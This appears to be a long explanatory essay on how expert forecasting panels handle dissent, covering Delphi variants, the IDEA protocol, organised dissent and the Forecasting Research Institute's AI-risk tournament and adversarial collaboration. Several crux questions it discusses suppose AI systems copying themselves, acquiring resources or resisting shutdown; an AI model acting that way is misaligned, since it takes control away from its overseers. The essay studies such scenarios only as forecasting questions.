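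In a later experiment, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023, *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*) tested whether the right people change their minds. They asked 252 people ten short-term yes-or-no questions, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. After answering, each participant read between 6 and 18 answers that other people had written earlier, with reasons. The researchers selected these answers so that two-thirds always contradicted the participant's own.

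Even so, participants changed at most just over one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, though on one question changes for the worse were clearly more common. Neither the number of answers people read nor the variety of reasons affected accuracy. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were more likely to change their answers, but less confident people were not.

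These results are less discouraging than they seem. Most participants started with the right answer on eight of the ten questions, so equal numbers of changes to right and wrong answers mean that people who were wrong changed more often. If 65 of 100 people start out right and five from each group switch, 14% of those who were wrong have switched, compared with 8% of those who were right. The experiment also removed one advantage of a real Delphi. When most people are right, seeing the majority's answer helps on balance, but here even the participants who were right saw a majority disagree with them.

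Nobody knows whether the majority is right about advanced AI, so a panel forecasting it has more reason to rely on arguments than on averages. An organiser could send out everyone's reasons after the first round, without the numbers, and hold the full list of forecasts until the second. The hidden-profile experiments support this order, since groups did much better when members exchanged facts before preferences.

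### Designs that look for lasting disagreement

Some versions of Delphi treat disagreement as a useful result. Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1970 to bring out the strongest opposing views on a policy question. Members rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and persuasiveness. The separate ratings show where members disagree, even when they hold the same position. For example, two members may both oppose a pause in AI development, one because it would delay new medicines and the other because governments couldn't enforce it. A forecasting panel could rate the arguments behind each forecast in a similar way, which would show whether the eight reject the dissenters' evidence or accept it but think it matters less.

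Another approach is to report clusters of answers instead of a single centre. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, warn that looking only for consensus can stifle real differences and produce artificial agreement. In their simulated surveys, they find the three-point band on a ten-point scale that contains the most answers. Another band counts as a cluster if it contains at least a set fraction of that number, and they suggest one-half or more.

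That threshold is too high for small minorities. The imaginary panel's main cluster has eight members, so a second cluster would need four, and the two dissenters would disappear from the results again. A threshold of one-quarter would keep them, but it would also admit more clusters that arise by chance.

Birko and colleagues also used the simulations to test nine measures of consensus, most of which depended heavily on how readily the simulated experts conformed. A high consensus score may therefore show only that the members conformed easily. The simulated questions had no correct answers, so the simulations can't show how conformity affects accuracy.

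In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each member first studies the question and makes a private estimate. Members then see one another's estimates, discuss them, and make a second private estimate. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is for clearing up ambiguous wording, sharing evidence and testing arguments, and nobody has to agree at the end.

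Each estimate has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the member's confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. This format can preserve doubts that a single number would hide. If a member of the majority gave a best guess of 2% but a highest plausible value of 20%, the dissenters would know that this person is open to persuasion.

Researchers have tested IDEA on geopolitical forecasts. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that it performed well against other methods. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* found that discussion made members' estimates somewhat less independent but improved the group's accuracy enough to compensate.

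Answers still tend to converge under IDEA, even though experts aren't asked to agree. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, a survey of how well African animals and plants survive under different land uses, the standard error of the experts' estimates fell after discussion for 85% of vertebrate scores and 88% of plant scores. Some of this narrowing is welcome, because the discussion cleared up differences in how experts had understood the questions. But narrowing can also occur because a dissenter gave in, and the scores alone don't show which happened. Notes from the discussion can help, and *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* points out that they can reveal rival causal models that deserve further study.

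Several teams have applied IDEA to AI risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model could solve on a hacking benchmark. They then estimated the probability that a criminal group with that model would successfully develop and deploy malware, and did the same for harder tasks. A panel can use this method to turn a vague dispute about dangerous AI into a series of conditional forecasts.

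The method can take a lot of work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), superforecasters ran the workshop between the two rounds. For one ransomware model, each expert had to give estimates and reasons for ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, or 50 sets in all. No workshop can discuss that many properly, so organisers should have experts discuss the ones on which they differ most.

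*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) states that experts need not reach a consensus or even change their first estimates. But it summarises the first round by the median to limit the effect of outliers. In the imaginary panel, the discussion would start from a median that doesn't show the dissenters' forecasts, so the organiser would have to bring those up separately.

### A Delphi of 272 experts on AI risk

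The largest recent Delphi on AI risk shows how much disagreement can remain after three rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks between September and November 2025. The experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, dividing 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to rights or democracy.

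Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of everyone's answers, along with the written reasons in full and in summary. This keeps minority answers visible when a median would hide them. In all, 214 people (79%) completed the three rounds.

The experts considered one future in which organisations and governments continue as they are, and another in which they take pragmatic, cost-effective steps against AI risks. In the first, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. In the second, it was above 10% for five and at least 5% for all 24. The table shows four of the risks that the experts rated as most severe:

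| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval for the average | Chance with pragmatic steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The confidence intervals show how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that typical estimates of expected harm clustered around "substantial", the middle level, but that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about dangerous capabilities, misaligned AI and the centralisation of power than about harms with a track record, such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method exposes these disputes without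 resolving them, and suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on the questions that divide them.

Some of the disagreement may come from the definition of catastrophe. A $100 billion loss from fraud and a million deaths from an engineered virus both count, so one expert may have been thinking of the first and another of the second. Asking about deaths and money separately would show how much of the disagreement remains.

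The survey form may also have made the answers look more settled than they were. To save time, it filled in each expert's previous answers in later rounds, so an expert who clicked through without thinking would appear to have kept the same view. An organiser who ends the rounds once answers are stable should ask members to confirm that they have reconsidered their answers, or have them start each round with a blank form.

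The survey makes catastrophic scenarios visible, and readers can use its public data to see the spread behind each average. It provides little evidence that the estimates are well calibrated. The experts had no forecasting record on such questions, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

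### Devil's advocates and authentic dissenters

Anonymous rounds protect dissenters who are already on the panel. If everyone starts with similar views, an organiser may have to create opposition. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks the group's proposal. In dialectical inquiry, one subgroup sets out a proposal and its assumptions, a second builds a rival proposal on opposite assumptions, and the two debate before the whole group decides.

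David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus-seeking in a 1986 laboratory study of business decisions. Groups using either form of organised dissent made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again. An organiser who wants the same people back for another survey should take this drawback of organised dissent seriously.

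Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, attribute the advantage to how well the groups used their members' abilities. Groups with organised dissent did better work than their average member would have done alone, but consensus groups did not. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, later compared the two kinds of dissent in 25 groups and found the opposite ranking. Groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions, although they took longer.

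In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy did better than simply relying on an expert's plan, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less conclusive. Valacich and Schwenk later wrote in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research had found both methods better than the expert approach.

Most of these results concern the quality of business plans, as judged by readers, so they don't show whether organised dissent improves forecasts. Many of the early comparisons did measure predictions, but in an artificial task where people learn to predict a number from several cues. Schweiger et al. call the results of those comparisons equivocal, and found signs that the order in which people read the material affected the results.

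One study did test forecasts in real working groups. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989) compared four methods on four sales forecasts: discussion to consensus, a dialectical debate, a Delphi survey, and choosing the member whom the group thought most accurate. All four beat the average of the members' initial forecasts. The largest improvements came from choosing one member and from the first round of the Delphi, in which people forecast again in private before seeing any feedback. The debate helped less. With only four forecasts, this ranking could easily change in another study.

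Another disadvantage of a devil's advocate is that everyone knows they may not mean what they say. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who truly held a minority view with people playing the part. Some role-players argued for what they believed, some argued against it, and some kept their own view hidden. Groups with an authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any kind of role-player. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for what they already believed.

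These experiments measured the number and quality of ideas, not calibration, but they suggest that the imaginary panel should let its two dissenters make their own case instead of asking one of the eight to make it for them. Even a dissenter who is wrong can be useful. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth says that much of a majority's power comes from its unanimity, and that a single challenge frees other people to disagree.

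If nobody on the panel holds the minority view, the organiser can invite someone from outside who does. A devil's advocate is a reasonable last resort, especially for checking the assumptions behind a forecast. Either way, members should record new private forecasts afterwards so the organiser can see whether the challenge changed anyone's mind.

### Premortems and rival teams

In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, people about to start a project imagine that it has already failed. Each person writes down why before the group compares answers. Since everyone has to give reasons for the failure, the group doesn't need a dissenter, and people can raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

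The method draws on experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. People explained an event more fully when they treated it as certain than as merely possible. Whether they imagined it in the past or the future made little difference. The experiments did not measure whether the reasons people gave turned out to be right.

A forecasting panel could run two premortems, with every member writing reasons for both outcomes. In the first, members imagine that it is 2029, AI has taken over AI research, and the majority's 2% forecast looks much too low. In the second, people still do most of the research in 2029, and the dissenters' 50% looks much too high. Running only the first would probably inflate the panel's probability, for the same reason that Tetlock's scenario exercises inflated probabilities. Even with both, the organiser should use the premortems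 to collect arguments and early warning signs, and ask for new forecasts only after members have considered both futures.

The most elaborate form of organised dissent is to give a minority its own team. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts examine the agency's secret evidence on the Soviet Union and write a competing assessment. Of the three outside teams, the one on Soviet strategic objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became famous as Team B. It argued that Moscow was seeking military superiority and that CIA analysts had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

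A separate team presented this view in full, with evidence and a detailed argument that readers could compare with the CIA's. But the organisers had chosen people who already took a hard line, and a Senate committee later criticised the narrow selection. With nobody on the team to object, some of its reasoning went badly wrong. When its members found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, they suggested that it might have done so anyway. They also expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the actual number was about 235.

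Team B presented a minority scenario, but its forecasts were poorly calibrated, at least for the bombers. A panel on AI could reduce that risk by giving each rival team one or two members who disagree with it. Both teams would also give probabilities for the same short-term questions before reading each other's reports. If the 1976 teams had done this for the number of Backfires the Soviet Union would build each year, readers would have had evidence about the forecast of 500 long before 1984.

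## Bringing opposed camps together on AI risk

The imaginary panel has two dissenters and eight colleagues, but the real debate about AI risk is between whole camps of forecasters. Members of a camp share a broad view, such as that AI could well destroy humanity this century or that it almost certainly won't. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought these camps together and rewarded them for engaging with each other's arguments. Neither camp persuaded the other, but both projects produced a detailed record of what each side thinks and why.

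### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats from AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. It had 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts give the same two numbers the other way round. The tournament had four stages:

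1. Participants forecast alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts.
3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams.
4. Each mixed team read another team's explanations, and members could revise their forecasts a last time.

The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would move other people's forecasts in the right direction, and the organisers rewarded these as well as accurate forecasts. Nobody yet knows which direction is right for a question about 2100, so the organisers also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, as in reciprocal scoring.

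The experts gave higher probabilities of extinction than the superforecasters for every cause, but the difference was largest for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Caused by AI before 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The two groups often agreed about AI's near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored 38 near-term questions across all topics and found the two groups about equally accurate.

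Some people blamed the tournament itself. Damien Laird, who wrote a post-mortem of it, recalled that team discussion fell off over the months. Peter McCluskey, a participant, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted he had been unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underhyped. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments that AI could cause human extinction before and had too little time to absorb them.

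### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a second project, which they designed partly to test these complaints. It brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. All 11 had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Many were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the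 population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. The sceptics read essays making the case for AI risk and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

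The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of even this small change was a response to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited policy responses to AI as the reason. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously than these participants expected.

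Some sceptics also gave written reasons for changing their forecasts that had little to do with arguments about AI. One doubled their forecast because most people's were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds. Another put the chance that they would change their forecast within seven years at about 50%, and realised the change would almost certainly be upwards. Anyone who expects their forecast to rise on average should raise it now, and this sceptic multiplied theirs by ten.

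### Whether the camps understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The camps might not have understood each other, or they might disagree about what will happen by 2030, what will happen after that, or how the world works in general.

To test the first, the organisers asked everyone at the end for the best three arguments on each side. The concerned participants' summaries of the sceptics' arguments mostly matched the sceptics' own: extinction needs many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is largely theoretical. The sceptics summarised the concerned side nearly as well, listing fast progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (known as alignment), and commercial pressure to be careless.

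The concerned camp's own list began with the claim that humanity will survive only if many things go right. None of the points the Forecasting Research Institute drew from the sceptics' summaries makes this claim, although it mirrors the sceptics' own main argument. A reader pointed out this important omission under the institute's online summary.

The organisers never asked participants directly whether the other side had understood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on both sides complained of misunderstandings. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in one part of the report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, though the project shows that lack of time and of basic familiarity with the arguments can't explain most of the gap.

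### Measuring a crux

To test the second explanation, participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned 33 into forecasting questions that took about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour. Each participant estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers worked out the forecast for a "no" from these numbers.

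They then ranked the questions by two measures. The value of information (VOI) is how much one person can expect to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people can expect the answer to reduce their disagreement.

Both measures use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the expected loss in log score from stating a probability *q* when the right one is *p*:

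KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Write *U* for the catastrophe and *C* for a "yes" to the crux. Then:

VOI = P(*C*) × KL(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × KL(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*))

A question has zero value of information (VOI) if neither answer would change a forecast. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, a participant gives a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030, but would keep the same forecast of catastrophe whether or not the attack happened.

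For VOD, the disagreement between two people with forecasts *a* and *b* is *D* = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*). Then:

VOD = *D* now − [*w* × *D* after "yes" + (1 − *w*) × *D* after "no"]

Here *w* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a "yes", with odds equal to the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means the pair can expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative one means they can expect to disagree more.

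The best crux for bringing the camps together concerned METR, the evaluation group, which was then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The pair with the median VOD on this question were a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the report calls Blake and Yael:

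| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, after "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, after "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

With base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the report's figures, Yael's KL divergence is 0.0066 after a "yes" and 0.0016 after a "no". Her VOI is therefore 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 = 0.0032. That is 1.35% of what she would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

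VOD uses the pair's combined probability of a "yes", which is 22.2%. Their disagreement is 0.493 now, 0.696 after a "yes" and 0.401 after a "no". The expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.467, so VOD is 0.026, or about 5% of the present disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this into 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap. Weighting the gaps after a "yes" and after a "no" by their probabilities gives a reduction of only 1.0 percentage points.

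### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The result is small partly because a consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they may hold after the answer, as in a conditional tree. If Blake shared Yael's 31.5% probability of a "yes", their expected gap would be 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7 points, the same as now. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks "yes" is less likely than Yael does, and a "no" would reassure her.

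VOD works the same way. It can't be positive for two consistent forecasters who agree on how likely the crux is. For a crux to be good, two people must therefore disagree about whether it will happen but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who is 99% sure that AGI is coming, and Bob, who gives it 1%. Both put the risk of catastrophe at 60% if it comes. Learning whether AGI is coming can be expected to remove about 40% of their disagreement.

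Flint, a sceptic, and Riley, a concerned participant, met only the first of these conditions. Flint gave the METR question a 1% chance of "yes" and Riley gave it 55%, but a "yes" would leave Flint's forecast at 1.3% and raise Riley's from 30% to 35%. The pair could still expect the answer to remove 23% of their disagreement, because the more likely "no" would lower Riley's forecast to 24%. The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

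Participants often disagreed about what an event would mean. One question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070. The concerned camp gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. Ten people thought such growth would signal higher risk, eight thought it would signal lower risk, and four saw no connection. Some took it as evidence that AI had become dangerously powerful, others that people could control powerful AI. Much public argument is about whether such growth will happen, but settling that question would leave this group as divided as before.

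Some answers would probably push the camps further apart. One question asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Riley, who put catastrophe at 30%, would lower that to 15% after a "yes" and raise it to about 34% after a "no". Claire, a sceptic, would not change her estimate either way. Since both expected a "no", the gap between them was likely to grow.

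Low starting forecasts also limit how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher. Resolving a crux in 2030 also leaves 70 years in which almost anything could happen. Several cruxes together might change forecasts more than one would, but the organisers didn't ask how people would react to combinations.

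Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. If the question is about an AI resisting shutdown, a concerned participant may think of a system defying governments, while a sceptic may think of a laboratory demonstration that barely meets the resolution rules. Part of their apparent disagreement about what a "yes" would mean could disappear if both saw the same event.

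The estimates were unstable. One question asked how likely catastrophe would be if two AI disasters occurred within three years, the second about ten times worse than the first. The concerned camp's median answer was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version, the latter below the camp's starting median. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

A ranking by VOI can also put the questions that matter most to a minority scenario near the bottom, because it gives little weight to unlikely events. The median sceptic gave the two disasters a chance of about 0.25% but would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if the disasters happened. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately. A panel should do the same, since when most members dismiss a scenario, they will usually consider its early signs unlikely too.

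### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The camps were closer on what might happen eventually. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

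The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. A few important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve much more slowly than software. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

A participant suggested asking about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. These are the median answers:

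| At least one bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns need not add up. Rosenberg and colleagues take the last row as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks over longer periods. But that row covers a wider set of outcomes as well as a longer period. Widening the outcomes alone, with the period still ending in 2100, cut the ratio between the camps' forecasts from about 170 to about five, but increased the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. The gap fell to 10 points only when the period was also extended.

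This is useful to anyone running a panel because it shows that a forecaster who answered 0.12% has serious worries that the original question didn't capture. One sceptic wrote that even a 1% risk is high. But the camps remain far apart on whether the danger will come in the 2040s or the 2400s, which a government needs to know when deciding what to do this decade. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting over centuries, either.

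### Why argument changed so few minds

The fourth explanation, a difference in worldview, covers several possibilities. Economist Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem helps to separate them. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states it, rational Bayesian agents (people who update by the rules of probability) can't disagree if they have identical priors, meaning the same probabilities before seeing any evidence, and if their present probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when each agent knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

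For example, two forecasters might both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. One has private evidence that triples the odds, which raises her estimate to 25%. The other has independent private evidence that divides the odds by three, which lowers his to 3.6%. Once they share their new estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is, combine it with their own, and return to 10% without exchanging any arguments.

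The camps didn't do this, so at least one condition must have failed. Participants discussed their forecasts on a shared platform, so ignorance of each other's numbers probably doesn't explain most of the gap. But participants didn't always report what they believed. One sceptic's answers to a series of questions implied a risk about a hundred times lower than their forecast. They said they had been "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. Such adjustments break the second condition, though they can hardly explain the gap between 0.12% and 20%.

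**Different priors** are a more plausible cause. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time. The concerned started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. People who start this far apart can respond perfectly to the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose a discovery is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A sceptic at 0.1% should move to 1%, and a concerned person at 25% should move to 77%, which triples the gap between them.

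Different priors don't fully explain why participants gave so little weight to the other side's opinion. Someone who learns that an equally careful person started with a very different prior has some reason to doubt their own. Most participants felt little such doubt, which suggests that they didn't regard the other camp as equally good judges of this question, and so the third condition wasn't met.

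**Distrust of long arguments** is one source of this lack of respect. The sceptics thought extinction would require a long series of unlikely steps, while the concerned thought survival would require many safeguards to hold. To illustrate with invented figures, if extinction takes four steps with a 20% chance each, its probability is 0.16%. If four safeguards must all hold and each has a 93% chance, the risk of catastrophe is 25%. These results are close to the two camps' starting medians, so much of the dispute may be about which outcome needs more conditions to be met. A concerned participant called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

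Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about what the distrust means. One argued that it counts as a worldview only if people apply it to every subject. If the concerned camp trusts long arguments about AI but not about other things, it may be making an exception for an idea it likes. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because past evidence supports the opposing view. A third thought that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was strong evidence against it. This third point would be more convincing if those records included questions about unprecedented technology. Settling the first point would require testing the two groups on another subject, which nobody has yet done.

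Social loyalty could also keep the camps apart. Among the cruxes resolving by 2030, the most informative one for each camp was whether its own people would change their minds. For the sceptics, this was whether the median forecast of the XPT superforecasters would rise to at least 5%. For the concerned, it was whether alignment researchers would change their minds, a question that had no information value for the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their peers' changes as a sign of new evidence than that they would follow the group out of deference. The forecasts are consistent with both explanations. An organiser could test them by first telling participants that respected peers had changed their minds, then giving the peers' reasons, and seeing which led participants to change their forecasts.

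Karger and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the XPT, which is that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions whose answers would not soon prove them wrong. They report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The second finding is stronger evidence because misjudging what other people believe is an error on any view of AI, while a person can sincerely think that AI is safe now and deadly later.

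The selection of participants limits all these interpretations. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already heard months of arguments in the XPT without raising their extinction forecasts to 1%. Anyone the arguments could easily move had probably already left the pool of sceptics. On the other side, recruiting through a foundation and its networks may have favoured people with a settled commitment to the subject. The lack of movement therefore shows that committed opponents rarely convert each other in eight weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about people in the middle, whom the project left out.

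### Reasons kept, calibration untested

The collaboration did very well at keeping minority scenarios in view. It published each camp's forecasts separately, along with its arguments, the other side's version of those arguments, and the events that would change its members' minds. If it had published only the median of all 22 final forecasts, readers would have seen 2.2%, the midpoint between the forecasts of the most worried sceptic (2%) and the least worried concerned participant (2.4%). The median would have been the same if the other 20 participants had given far more extreme forecasts.

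Splitting the panel into two camps still hid differences within each camp. At the end, the sceptics' forecasts ran from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000, and the concerned camp's ran from 2.4% to 55%. People within each camp also disagreed about which cruxes mattered and which way an answer should move their forecasts. Reporting a median for each camp is better than reporting one for the whole panel, but listing every forecast is better still.

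Neither project shows which camp is calibrated. Whether forecasters can state an opponent's argument or hold firm in their own view doesn't establish whether their forecasts are accurate. Most of the cruxes resolve by 2030, which will show which camp better predicted AI's near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan for a similar check on the XPT, to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk. Even a clear difference wouldn't show how well forecasting skill over eight years carries over to forecasts for 2100.

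### What happens in other adversarial collaborations

Scientists who run adversarial collaborations on other subjects change their minds more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that they had learned when each side's theory holds. One said that people become a little more open-minded but don't change their minds much.

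Most respondents to Isch and colleagues' survey found the collaboration harder than an ordinary project, mainly because the two sides had to agree on methods in advance. They reported few serious conflicts and generally thought the results were better than their usual work. The survey probably overstates the method's success. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, and those who did reply were judging their own work.

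These scholars could run an experiment and look at the result, while the AI camps in the 2023 project could only forecast what they would think in 2030. That is a reason to build a collaboration on AI risk around questions that can be tested within months, such as what current models do in a safety evaluation, and to bring the same people back when the results arrive.

AI models may be able to do some of this work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute among psychologists about whether members of minorities stand out so much that people overestimate their numbers. In a project on AI risk, a model could suggest cruxes, point out inconsistent forecasts and draft summaries of each side's case. Since the companies that build the models have a stake in the debate, both camps should approve any summary before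 others rely on it.

### Running such a project

An organiser who wants to bring opposed camps together could proceed as follows:

1. Let each camp choose some of its own representatives, and add people with forecasts in between. Include one or two who have changed sides, since they know which arguments moved them.
2. Collect private forecasts for several outcomes and dates. A single question about extinction by 2100 would have hidden the sceptics' worries about later centuries.
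3. Have each side write out the other's case, and keep revising it until the other side accepts it. The 2023 project skipped this check.
4. Ask pairs of opponents to write cruxes together. Look for events that one expects and the other doesn't, and that both would read the same way. Describe each event in enough detail that both picture the same thing.
5. Choose neutral judges for the cruxes. One question in 2023 depended on a panel that the concerned camp would pick, so a "yes" was unlikely to impress the sceptics.
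6. Ask for forecasts after both a "yes" and a "no", check that they are consistent with the overall forecast, and give people an hour for the most important questions. Ask about a few combinations of answers too.
7. Rank the cruxes by VOI and VOD, and keep a separate list of unlikely events that would cause large changes.
8. Have members record the reason for every change to a forecast, and say whether it was an argument, outside news or other people's numbers.
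9. Collect final forecasts in private and publish all of them, grouped by camp, with each camp's reasons in its own words.
10. Bring everyone back as the cruxes resolve, and compare how far they move with how far they said they would. In 2023, concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts within weeks when governments began to respond.

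## Combining the forecasts

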